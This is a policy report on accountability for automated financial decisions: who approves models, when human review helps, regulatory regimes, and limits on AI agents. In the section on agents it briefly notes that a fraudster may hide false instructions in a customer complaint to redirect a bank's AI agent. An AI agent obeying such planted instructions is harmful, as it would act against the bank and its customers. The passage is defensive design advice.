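The rules on shared approval are especially useful because they specify who counts as an approver when several people sign off. If a technologist approves a trading algorithm's capacity to handle heavy volumes and a risk manager approves its position limits, both count because they have approved different aspects. If the head of a trading desk approves the strategy and her director then reviews her decision in detail and approves it, only the director counts. If the firm's procedures let him countersign without a detailed review, both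 count, so neither can avoid responsibility because he didn't read what he signed.

A separate set of rules, which the UK inherited from the EU, requires firms to designate people to make certain decisions about algorithmic trading. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. The regulation also requires a designated person to review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made, in more depth for bigger changes. When an algorithm's functions change, the firm must tell the traders in charge of it and the compliance and risk staff.

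This layer of accountability sits below the senior manager and applies only to trading. In the same part of the Handbook, one example of someone who may need a certificate is the head of a unit that decides whether to accept credit applicants, but no function covers approving or changing the credit model. Employees who deal with clients may also need certificates, but the FCA says this is unlikely to extend to roles that are simple or largely automated. A broker that automates its client-facing work could therefore end up with fewer certified staff and no certificate for whoever released the software.

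A bank could still copy the trading rules voluntarily. For each important credit or fraud model, it would record who approved the launch, who approved each later change, who manages monitoring and who decides whether the model still complies. The senior manager would then know whom to ask when something goes wrong, and the people named in the record would know they had made a decision.

### What the 2026 reforms change

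The certification regime has become less certain since July 2025, when the government said that it and the regulators aimed to halve the regulatory burden of the whole system. The first changes, published in April 2026, were modest. Firms can now certify staff by email and as part of annual appraisals. From 10 July, people in overlapping certification roles no longer needed a separate certificate for each, which the FCA expected to remove about 15% of certified roles. Someone who approves trading algorithms and also runs a significant business unit may therefore need only one certificate, but the firm should still keep a record of both jobs.

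Two other changes matter more for algorithms. Firms now have up to six months to tell the regulators about changes to a statement of responsibilities, and if there were several, they need to send only the latest version. A bank could transfer a credit model between executives in January and again in April, and the FCA might hear nothing until July. The bank still has to keep a full record, and for an algorithm it should include the exact date of each transfer, because a fault may have begun the week before a transfer.

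The FCA also raised some of the financial thresholds for its top tier, "enhanced" firms, by 30%. Some firms will drop into the core tier, where the chief operations and chief risk functions do not apply. If such a firm had made the holder of either function accountable for its algorithms, it would need to check whether that person was still a senior manager.

Larger changes depend on Parliament. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government confirmed that it would remove the certification regime and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Most respondents to its consultation supported the changes. Firms with many certified staff said they carried out thousands of annual assessments that seemed to add little, while a minority of respondents feared weaker accountability below senior manager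 level. Ministers introduced the bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, and it had reached committee stage by early July. Simmons & Simmons thought then that it could become law by the end of the year, but warned of political delays.

The bill would remove the certification regime's statutory basis and leave the FCA and PRA to decide what to put in their own rulebooks, so it would not by itself abolish the trading-algorithm function. The government has promised to time the repeal to avoid a gap. Respondents wanted any replacement to concentrate on roles with real potential to harm consumers or markets. A person who can release a trading algorithm fits that description better than most, so the FCA is unlikely to drop the function. It could also extend the function to people who approve important credit and fraud models, which would be a better use of certificates than many of the present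 ones.

The bill would also let regulators accept notice of some senior appointments instead of approving them in advance. Simmons & Simmons sees a case for including SMF18, the role that a head of lending might hold, among these appointments. She would have the same duties as any other senior manager, but the FCA might not have assessed her before she took charge of the bank's credit model.

### How other countries attach duties to individuals

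Other financial centres have reached different answers, from a legal duty on a named executive to almost none.

| Place | What attaches to the individual | How the person takes up the role |
|---|---|---|
| UK | A duty to take reasonable steps in a recorded area of the business; fines and bans | Regulators approve senior managers in advance |
| Ireland | A similar duty, with a statement of responsibilities, at banks, insurers and some investment firms | The Central Bank of Ireland approves senior appointments in advance |
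| Australia | Duties of honesty, care and reasonable steps; loss of deferred bonus; disqualification | The firm judges suitability and registers the person |
| Hong Kong | At securities firms, named charge of one of eight core functions, including information technology | The regulator approves heads of overall management and key business lines; the firm gives notice of the others |
| Singapore | Identified responsibility for a core function, under guidelines rather than binding rules | The firm assesses most senior managers itself |
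| EU | Mainly duties on the firm and its board | Regulators assess board members at banks |
| US | Mainly duties on the firm; regulators can fine or ban individuals for misconduct | No general scheme for naming a senior manager for each area |

None of the five jurisdictions with named accountable individuals has a separate role for AI. Hong Kong comes closest, since a securities firm there must have a manager in charge of information technology. It must also have one for each key business line, so it has to choose between them, as a UK bank does. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime adds a sanction that does not depend on a ban. The firm must hold back part of an accountable person's bonus for several years and reduce it if they fail in their duties. The delay is useful because a model's faults may take a year or more to appear.

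Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has addressed AI more directly. Its guidelines on individual accountability took effect in 2021, and in November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk, with comments due by the end of January 2026. Under the proposals, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess how much each use matters. The inventory would be much like the list a UK firm needs, but the firm would decide which executive is accountable for each item.

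The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that provide and use AI. For high-risk systems, which include those that score individuals' creditworthiness, a firm using the system must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Those people may be reviewers or supervisors well below the board, so assigning them does not determine who is accountable. Recent changes to EU banking law are closer to the UK model, since they require banks to write down the duties of individual board members and senior managers.

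The US has one rule similar to the UK's on algorithmic trading. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, requires people who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares to register as securities traders. This rule covers designers, whereas the UK rule focuses on whoever approves the algorithm. In other areas, American executives face less personal accountability of this kind, and several firms told the UK government that its accountability regime deters candidates from the US. This is a drawback of naming people, though it may matter less if those candidates are unwilling to answer for the business.

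### Four executives and one credit model

Take a UK bank that uses a model to approve or refuse personal loans. The head of retail lending chooses the threshold. The chief operations officer runs the computers and buys the data. The chief risk officer's team tests the model once a year, and the customer service director handles complaints from refused applicants. The head of lending's statement of responsibilities contains this entry:

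> Responsible for the retail lending business, including the appropriate use of AI.

The operations chief's statement mentions "technology, including AI systems", the risk chief's mentions "oversight of model risk", and the customer service director's mentions "complaints", so every part of the process seems to have someone responsible for it.

Suppose a bank's operations team switches to a cheaper supplier of the bank-account data used by its lending model. The new feed records monthly salaries correctly but leaves income blank for people whose pay is irregular, and the model treats a blank as zero. Say the bank gets 4,000 applications a week, 400 of them from self-employed people. It used to refuse 20% of both groups, and now refuses 45% of the self-employed. That is 100 extra refusals a week, but the overall refusal rate rises only from 20% to 22.5%, which the head of lending takes for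 normal variation. The fault lasts eight weeks and causes 800 extra refusals.

All four executives have an explanation. The new feed arrived on time every day, so the operations chief's checks found nothing wrong. The risk chief's team had tested the model, and it had not changed. The customer service director answered a few dozen complaints one by one. The head of lending did not know about the new supplier. She might add that the only words about algorithms in her entry refer to AI, so they do not cover this model, which is an old scorecard.

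She would probably still have to answer to the FCA, because she runs the lending business and the vague wording does not release her. But nobody at the bank had a clear duty to look at refusals by type of applicant after a change in the data, or to stop the model if they looked wrong. A more useful entry would read:

> The accountable person answers for all automated decisions to approve, refuse or price personal loans, whatever the method and whoever supplies it, and for their effects on applicants. They approve each launch and each change to the threshold, the model or its data. They review refusal rates by type of applicant every week and act on unexplained changes. They can suspend automated decisions at any time without a colleague's consent. The chief operations officer answers for the quality of the data and gives notice before changing it. The chief risk officer answers for independent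 testing, including after changes to the data. The customer service director reports patterns in complaints.

The other three statements need the matching duties, or nobody will be obliged to do what the last three sentences require. With all four statements in place, the operations chief has to tell the head of lending about the new supplier before the switch, and the risk chief's team has a reason to run some old applications through the new feed. If the team misses the blanks, the first weekly report will show the 45% refusal rate. The head of lending can then send self-employed applicants to her underwriters after about 100 wrongful refusals instead of 800.

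The wording avoids the term "AI", so nobody can argue about whether a scorecard counts as AI. It also leaves out the model's name and version, because including them would force the bank to rewrite the statement at every upgrade. The details belong after the general duty, because a manager with only a list of tasks could claim that anything missing from it was someone else's job.

Before the bank sends the new statement to the regulators, it should check that the head of lending does approve each change to the data, as the entry says. If the operations chief can still sign a contract for new data without her agreement, the entry is false, and the bank has to change how it buys data before it sends the statement.

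## Deciding which decisions need a human reviewer

A head of lending who is accountable for her bank's automated loan decisions has to decide which of them a member of staff should check. The law determines part of that choice. In the EU and the UK, it mostly gives customers a right to have a person review a decision after it is made. US federal law requires lenders to give reasons for their decisions but not to provide a human reviewer.

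### Article 22 and two EU court rulings

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can put their case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

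An EU lender can therefore refuse loans automatically if it fits one of the exceptions and has staff available to handle objections. Or it can have a loan officer decide each case and argue that Article 22 does not apply. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, that argument works only if the officer has the authority and competence to change the decision and gives each case more than a token review.

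The SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) made the second approach riskier. SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency, sells scores that predict whether people will pay their debts. A rejected loan applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that applicants would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender would not know enough to explain the score.

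Suppose a loan officer reads every file but refuses everyone whose score is below a certain number. After SCHUFA, the score still falls under Article 22 even though she signs the decision. The Court did not say how much reliance on a score brings it under the article, so a lender that wants her involvement to count needs evidence that she sometimes departs from the score, and of her reasons. Part of that evidence is the override rate, the share of automated decisions that human reviewers change. A low rate may only mean that the scores are good, but a rate of zero over thousands of files would be hard to explain.

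The second ruling, Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), concerned the explanation a company must give. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

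This kind of explanation makes a later review much more useful because applicants know what to dispute. For example, an applicant who learns that the bank recorded their income as zero, and not just that their score was too low, can send in a tax return.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, a newer EU rule that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing. They can get an explanation and have the lender review the decision. Adding a loan officer at the end does not remove this right, because the assessment still involves automated processing. The directive does not cover mortgages.

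### The AI Act's oversight duties

The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act cover credit scoring of individuals but not systems for detecting financial fraud. Companies that supply credit-scoring systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027.

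These duties do not require a person to check every score. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters could have required similar review of each credit decision, but did not. A lender could comply by having trained staff watch for patterns in the scores, provided they have the ability and authority to intervene.

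### The UK's looser rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to a guide from the vendor GLACIS (2026). A firm can now automate a significant decision without meeting one of Article 22's three exceptions, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. A life insurer that prices policies from medical histories therefore still faces tight limits. A lender that uses only financial data can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for handling personal data, including its own legitimate interests.

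The firm must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and firms must consider how far profiling produced the result. A UK bank whose staff always follow the score would face a similar problem to the one in SCHUFA, although that ruling does not bind UK courts.

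A UK bank can now automate all its loan refusals, as long as it has enough staff to review the cases of people who object. If a bank refuses 800 applications a week and 5% of those applicants ask for a human review, it has 40 cases to review, which takes 30 hours at 45 minutes each. The bank should plan for more, because a faulty data feed would produce extra refusals and extra objections in the same week.

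### Reasons without a reviewer in the US

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation normally require a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. This "adverse action notice" must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low, even if its model is hard to explain. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the applicant can also get a free copy of it and dispute any errors. But these rules do not entitle anyone to have a person reconsider the decision.

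Under the American approach, every refused applicant can learn the reasons, including people who would never ask for a review, but someone who spots a mistake may have to apply again and hope for a better result. A lender free to design its own process should give reasons to everyone and offer a reviewer to anyone who disputes them.

### Before the decision, on request, or in samples

A firm can have people review decisions before they take effect, when a customer asks, or in samples afterwards. Reviewing decisions before they take effect protects customers who would never complain, but it is the slowest and most expensive kind of review, and reviewers with too many cases may stop reading them properly. Many firms limit it to exceptions, such as applications that score close to the threshold.

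Review on request costs much less, and the customer often brings information the firm did not have. But it misses people who do not know they can ask or who give up after one phone call, and these will include some of the customers whom a wrong decision hurts most. A firm that relies on review on request should make it easy for customers to ask for one.

Sampling finds faults that the other two would miss, including bad approvals, which nobody complains about at the time. Larger samples can rule out lower error rates. If reviewers check 300 decisions chosen at random and find no mistakes, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number checked.) But if only 30 of the 300 applicants were self-employed, finding no mistakes rules out only error rates above 10% for that group. A bank worried about self-employed applicants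 should draw a separate sample of them.

Sampling helps customers outside the sample only if the firm acts on what reviewers find. If reviewers discover that the system misread one type of payslip, the firm should find every application with that type of payslip and reopen the ones it refused.

### A test for reviewing before the decision

Where the law leaves the choice open, a firm should ask how long it can wait, whether it can undo the decision, how much a mistake would hurt the customer, how many such decisions it makes, and whether a reviewer could draw on anything the model cannot. For example, a loan officer who sees only the credit file and the score can do little more than repeat the model's work, probably less consistently. She adds something if she can phone the applicant, use a document that the model cannot process, or recognise a situation that was rare among past borrowers.

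A rough calculation combines most of these factors. Let w be the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of those mistakes that a reviewer would catch, and H the average harm from each one. Reviewing a decision prevents harm worth w × c × H on average. Review is worthwhile if this exceeds the combined cost of the reviewer's time, the harm from the delay, and the harm from changing correct decisions.

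Suppose 4% of a bank's mortgage refusals are wrong, a reviewer would catch half of those, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant £5,000. Reviewing a refusal prevents £100 of harm on average and costs perhaps £30 for 40 minutes of an underwriter's time. Now suppose half of all card blocks are wrong and each mistake does £10 of harm, but a reviewer who sees only what the model saw would catch a tenth of them. Reviewing a block prevents 50p of harm on average and costs £2.50 for five minutes' work, while the customer waits at the till. These figures are invented, and the share of errors that reviewers catch is the hardest to know. Experiments suggest that firms should not assume it is high.

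A firm should also consider the most serious harm a decision could cause, as well as the typical harm. An average loss of £10 may include a customer who cannot pay for medicine. Legal rights to a human reviewer apply regardless of the result of the calculation.

### Four decisions

A mortgage refusal is a good candidate for human review before it is issued. The lender usually has days to decide, and the number of refusals is manageable. The applicant can apply elsewhere but may lose the house in the meantime. Most importantly, an underwriter can find out facts missing from the model's data, such as that a missed payment was caused by a bank's error or that a new employment contract starts next month. The lender should also review a sample of its approvals, since a family that cannot afford its mortgage is worse off than one that never got it.

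A bank blocks card payments thousands of times a day, with a fraction of a second to decide each time, and can usually undo a block within minutes. The customer knows whether the payment is genuine, so a text message asking them to confirm it will correct more mistakes than an analyst would, at almost no cost. The bank should let the system decide, review a sample of its decisions, and give customers who cannot use the message a quick way to reach a member of staff.

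An account closure may start from the same fraud alert but needs different treatment. Someone who loses their only account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, and may struggle to open another. There is normally time to check before closing an account. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, UK payment firms must generally give 90 days' notice and explain their reasons, with exceptions for matters such as suspected serious crime. A reviewer can examine where the money came from and ask the customer for documents, although the law against tipping off suspects may limit what the reviewer can say.

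If the bank fears that money is about to disappear, it can freeze the account automatically and have a person decide whether to close it. This lets the bank act quickly without automating the step that is hardest to reverse. The reviewer needs a deadline, because a three-week freeze feels much like a closure to a customer with rent due.

An algorithm may make a trade in less than a millisecond, and the firm usually cannot undo it unless the other side or the exchange agrees. Irreversibility would normally be a reason for review, but a person who paused each order would defeat the purpose of the algorithm and would seldom have better information about the price. Firms instead set limits in advance, and a person reviews only the rare order that breaks one. The trading rules that the UK inherited from the EU require automatic checks on the price, value and volume of each order. If a check blocks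 an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk staff must verify it and a designated individual must authorise it.

### The five levels in the Mills Review

The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, offers a way to describe what the person does in each of these arrangements. It drew on 140 written submissions and, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Mills sets out five autonomy levels, which measure how much an AI system does by itself, and names each one after the role left to the human. He took them from a 2025 essay on AI agents published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. His examples from risk and compliance work include these:

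| Level | Human's role | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Summarises a customer's identity file when an analyst asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Builds a money-laundering case file together with an investigator |
| 3 | Consultant | Recommends lending decisions for small businesses, while underwriters guide unusual cases |
| 4 | Approver | Investigates suspicious activity and drafts the report to the authorities, which an analyst approves |
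| 5 | Observer | Adapts its detection methods and pursues investigations, while people watch for deterioration |

A person can review every decision even at level 4, the second-highest level of autonomy, so a firm that requires human approval of every report may be less cautious than it assumes. By the time the analyst at level 4 sees a case, the AI has already chosen which transactions to examine. She can check the draft for mistakes, but she will find it harder to notice a payment that was left out. The investigator at level 2 is more likely to notice it because he helped gather the evidence.

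This helps to explain why Mills found human control harder to show at the last two levels. Berchem notes that effective oversight already becomes difficult at level 4 in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a commentary from the law firm Burges Salmon. A firm can produce a record of every approval at that level, but the record does not prove that anyone thought about the case. At level 5 nobody approves individual actions, so the firm has to show control through the limits it set, the results it monitored and the occasions when someone stepped in.

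The essay and the review differ on what an observer can do. In the essay, as Berchem describes it, an observer can watch the system and switch it off, but cannot change its course. Mills expects observers to intervene when a system moves outside agreed limits. His version is more practical for a bank. If a lending system starts to misjudge self-employed applicants, the head of lending needs a way to send those applications to underwriters without stopping every other loan.

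Mills would choose the level of each AI use by the risk of the activity and whether the firm can reverse the action, as well as by technical capability. He does not expect every use to reach level 5. He expects firms to automate routine actions that are easy to reverse, and to keep human approval or review for complex complaints, disputed transactions and possible fraud. Risk and reversibility are sensible criteria, but they leave out what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who has only the information the model used adds little to a risky and irreversible decision. Mills partly covers this elsewhere by asking firms to decide what information reviewers should get and how they should record any challenge.

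The level does not show how dangerous a system is either. A level 5 system that moves £20 into a customer's savings account, and can move it back the next day, needs less supervision than a level 3 system that recommends refusing mortgages.

### The regulators' criticism, and the case for reviewers

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board questioned whether firms using generative AI should rely at all on a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks individual outputs. According to the Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, they considered such checks an inadequate way to manage the risks. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they had the technology.

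A firm that puts a human reviewer at the end of a bad process may feel safe enough to leave the process unfixed. If a chatbot gives wrong answers about overdraft fees because it reads an old price list, a reviewer might correct 50 answers a day without anyone replacing the list. An executive who is accountable for the whole process has a reason to ask why the corrections are necessary.

The criticism applies less well to decisions that can seriously harm one person. However low the executive gets the error rate, a wrongly refused applicant still needs someone to look at their case. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, reports that 67% of consumers surveyed for the Mills Review were highly concerned about a lack of protection if AI in finance went wrong. This concern mainly supports review on request, because people can get redress without someone approving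 every decision in advance.

Reviewers also help the accountable executive notice changes. If underwriters overturn 3% of refusals one month and 9% the next, something has probably changed in the model, the data or the applicants. A bank without reviewers would need another way to detect this. It would also gradually lose the people who can assess a loan without the system, and it would need them if it ever had to switch the system off.

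According to Slaughter and May, the Mills Review recommends that the FCA develop its own AI to the consultant and approver levels, but not to the observer level, with human supervisors remaining responsible. If the FCA is to have a person review an AI system's output before making an important decision about a bank, it is reasonable for a bank to do the same before closing a customer's account.

The two positions are compatible. Reviewers should check decisions where they know something the automated system does not and a mistake would cause serious harm. The accountable executive should answer for whether reviewers have the time and information to do so.

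### Agents that take several steps

AI agents make it harder to choose which decisions a person should review, because an agent takes a series of actions and no single one may look like the decision. For example, a bank's agent that handles complaints about fees might read the message, find the account, check the charges, work out a refund, pay it, write to the customer and close the complaint. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes all seven correctly about 93% of the time, and would complete a 20-step task correctly about 82% of the time.

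Agents are taking on longer tasks. Mills cites research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. Measured by how long the tasks take a person, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A bank could not accept that success rate for refunds, so it has to measure its own agent on its own work. Four UK regulators found in joint work, summarised by Financial Institutions News, that most AI agents still needed close supervision and handled only a few steps.

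If a person had to approve all seven steps, the agent would save the bank little time, and the reviewer would probably soon stop reading. Berchem lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the risks that the Knight Institute essay identifies at level 4. It is usually better to restrict what the agent can do and require approval at only a few points.

Spending limits should apply to the total as well as to each payment. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 complaints a day and can refund up to £50 each time. A fault that made it pay everyone the maximum would cost £100,000 in a day. If refunds normally total £15,000 a day, a daily limit of £20,000 would allow these and cut the maximum loss to a fifth. The bank also needs a limit per customer, or the agent could pay a £120 refund in three parts without anyone's approval.

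Spending limits don't protect a customer whose valid complaint the agent rejects, because rejecting it saves the bank money and so never triggers a spending alarm. The bank should review a sample of rejected complaints and let any customer who disputes a rejection reach a person.

**Permitted actions** are what the agent can do. The complaints agent needs to read accounts, refund fees and send messages, but it doesn't need to change addresses or close accounts. The bank should enforce the list in its own systems rather than only in the agent's written instructions, because the agent may misread them, or a fraudster may hide false instructions in a complaint. The bank should also consider how actions could be combined. Changing an address and ordering a replacement card are both routine, but together they can send a working card to a thief.

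Approval points belong just before steps the bank cannot easily undo, such as paying a large refund. The reviewer should see the customer's original message and the account records as well as the agent's summary, since the summary may be wrong. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient after approval, it should need approval again. If nobody replies, the agent should wait rather than go ahead after a set time, and the bank should tell the customer about the delay.

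### The FCA's expectations in November 2026

The FCA set out its expectations for AI agents on 24 November 2026. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates and what controls they need, both in real time and under stress. Limits that work on an ordinary day may fail under stress. If an outage triples the number of complaints, the agent in the example could reach its £20,000 limit before midday and send the remaining complaints to a review team sized for a normal afternoon. The bank has to decide beforehand whether to raise the limit, bring in more staff or let customers wait.

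The FCA has not fixed a spending limit for AI agents or said which steps need approval. It relies mainly on existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator also said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Firms therefore have to work out the details themselves, and a firm that lets an agent move money but cannot explain the agent's limits will struggle to show that it has met these expectations.

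Customers will also use their own agents. Mills describes someone who asks an agent to book a standard train fare from London to Cardiff that evening. The agent checks the customer's diary, chooses a train and pays. The customer has approved the purpose of the payment but has never seen the payment. Mills notes that existing payment rules are based on the assumption that a human approves each payment. He expects agents to work under mandates with limits, which customers set in advance and can withdraw. He also warns that consent given once may not be enough for an agent that goes on acting for months.

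Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to prepare for such customers. A firm has to work out how it will know when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what it could be liable for if it does.

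According to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026), the company behind a customer's agent may need a licence if the agent goes beyond giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging borrowing. A bank that receives a payment order from an unlicensed company's agent may have no other regulated firm to share the blame.

Until a bank can establish who would bear a loss caused by someone else's agent, it is likely to ask for human confirmation at every step, according to Freshfields' account of the Mills Review. That would remove much of the benefit of having an agent, and customers who confirm everything may stop reading what they confirm. A bank could instead accept small payments to recipients the customer has paid before, and ask the customer to confirm only large payments and payments to new recipients.

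A customer who taps "confirm" has agreed to a payment, but cannot tell whether the bank's systems have misread the agent's mandate or missed a fraud. The bank's own staff still need to check samples of confirmed payments and respond when a customer says the agent exceeded its mandate.

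## How well human reviewers catch errors

Human reviewers make automated decisions more accurate only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. That is hard when the model is usually right, and people in experiments have often failed to do it.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a bank's model gets 2% of its loan decisions wrong, and reviewers check every decision. They correct 30% of the model's errors but wrongly overturn 2% of its correct decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, the model gets 200 wrong, and the reviewers fix 60 of these and leave 140. They also spoil 196 of the 9,800 that were right, so the bank ends up with 336 wrong decisions. Review has raised the error rate from 2% to 3.36%:

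0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0336

To see when review helps, let w again be the share of decisions that are wrong and c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and let v be the share of correct decisions that they overturn. The final error rate is w(1 − c) + (1 − w)v, which is lower than w only if:

c / v > (1 − w) / w

When 2% of automated decisions are wrong, reviewers correct more errors than they introduce only if the share of errors they catch is more than 49 times (0.98 ÷ 0.02) the share of correct decisions they overturn. Reviewers who overturn 2% of correct decisions would have to catch more than 98% of the errors. Reviewers who catch 30% of the errors must overturn less than about 0.6% of correct decisions.

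The bank can lower the required ratio by choosing which cases the reviewers see. If the model is wrong about 20% of the applications that score close to the threshold, the required ratio for those applications is only 4. The same reviewers would then cut that error rate to 15.6%.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If leaving an error in place does ten times as much harm as creating a new one, the 49 falls to 4.9. An applicant wrongly refused a mortgage might accept that weighting, but a bank that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one might not.

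The reviewers in this example change 256 of 10,000 decisions, but only 60 of those changes (23%) are improvements. A bank could not see this from the override rate alone, and might take that rate as evidence of careful work. Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. A bank can estimate the share that are right by having an experienced underwriter re-examine a sample of them.

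### Lending professionals and a biased adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 lending and recruitment professionals in Germany and Italy, 705 of them from banking.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. In the lending half of the experiment, each applicant received a loan of 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and chose how many to send back. The researchers trained two models to predict who would repay well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" model used neither. Each banking professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, either alone or with grades from one of the models. Their pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants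 had sent back.

| Help available | Average repayment from the applicants they chose | Average repayment if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |

Working alone, the professionals chose applicants no better than chance, and neither model improved their choices. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

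The generic AI's grades still had some influence and shifted choices away from Italians. The results on gender are less clear. Gaudeul and colleagues say in their summary that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, but in their detailed results they say it reduced an existing bias against men.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, concluded that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They disagreed with the machine often and gained nothing by it, a problem a bank would miss if it worried only about reviewers who agree with everything.

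The AI's lead in the table is probably exaggerated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants. The professionals also had only a few facts about each person, and the models had nearly all of the same facts, so the experiment is weak evidence about underwriters who can find out more.

### Knowing when the model is wrong

A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad will override the wrong decisions. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested this ability with 732 members of the American public. Each participant read about 40 real loans and estimated the chance that the borrower would default, earning more for accurate estimates. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model that supplied the advice would rate the defaulter as riskier about 71% of the time.

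Most of the groups that saw the model's estimate predicted better than the group that did not. But participants could not judge the model's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. The participants were not loan officers, so the result suggests that professionals might have the same problems but does not show that they do.

A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured performance differences in units of standard deviation to compare unlike tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

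The effect of combining people with AI depended on which did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

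If so, that is another reason to use reviewers where they have information the model lacks. Results varied so widely between experiments that a bank cannot use the averages to predict how well its own reviewers will do. Models have also improved since 2023, so the AI alone is now more likely to outperform a human alone.

### Automation bias, and the thin evidence on fraud analysts

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Green's article on government algorithms cites London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

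Participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, also followed AI recommendations. They chose three of five candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the simulated AI's racial bias. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little else to base their choices on, which may explain why they followed the advice more closely than the lending professionals did. A bank might expect the same from reviewers who see a score and little other information.

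There seem to be few published measurements of how accurately fraud analysts review payments. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, uses assumed figures. Its simulated analysts stop 85% of flagged payments from hijacked accounts, but only 55% of those in which a fraudster has tricked the customer into paying, and they wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate ones. The lower figure for scams is plausible, since those payments come from the customer's own device.

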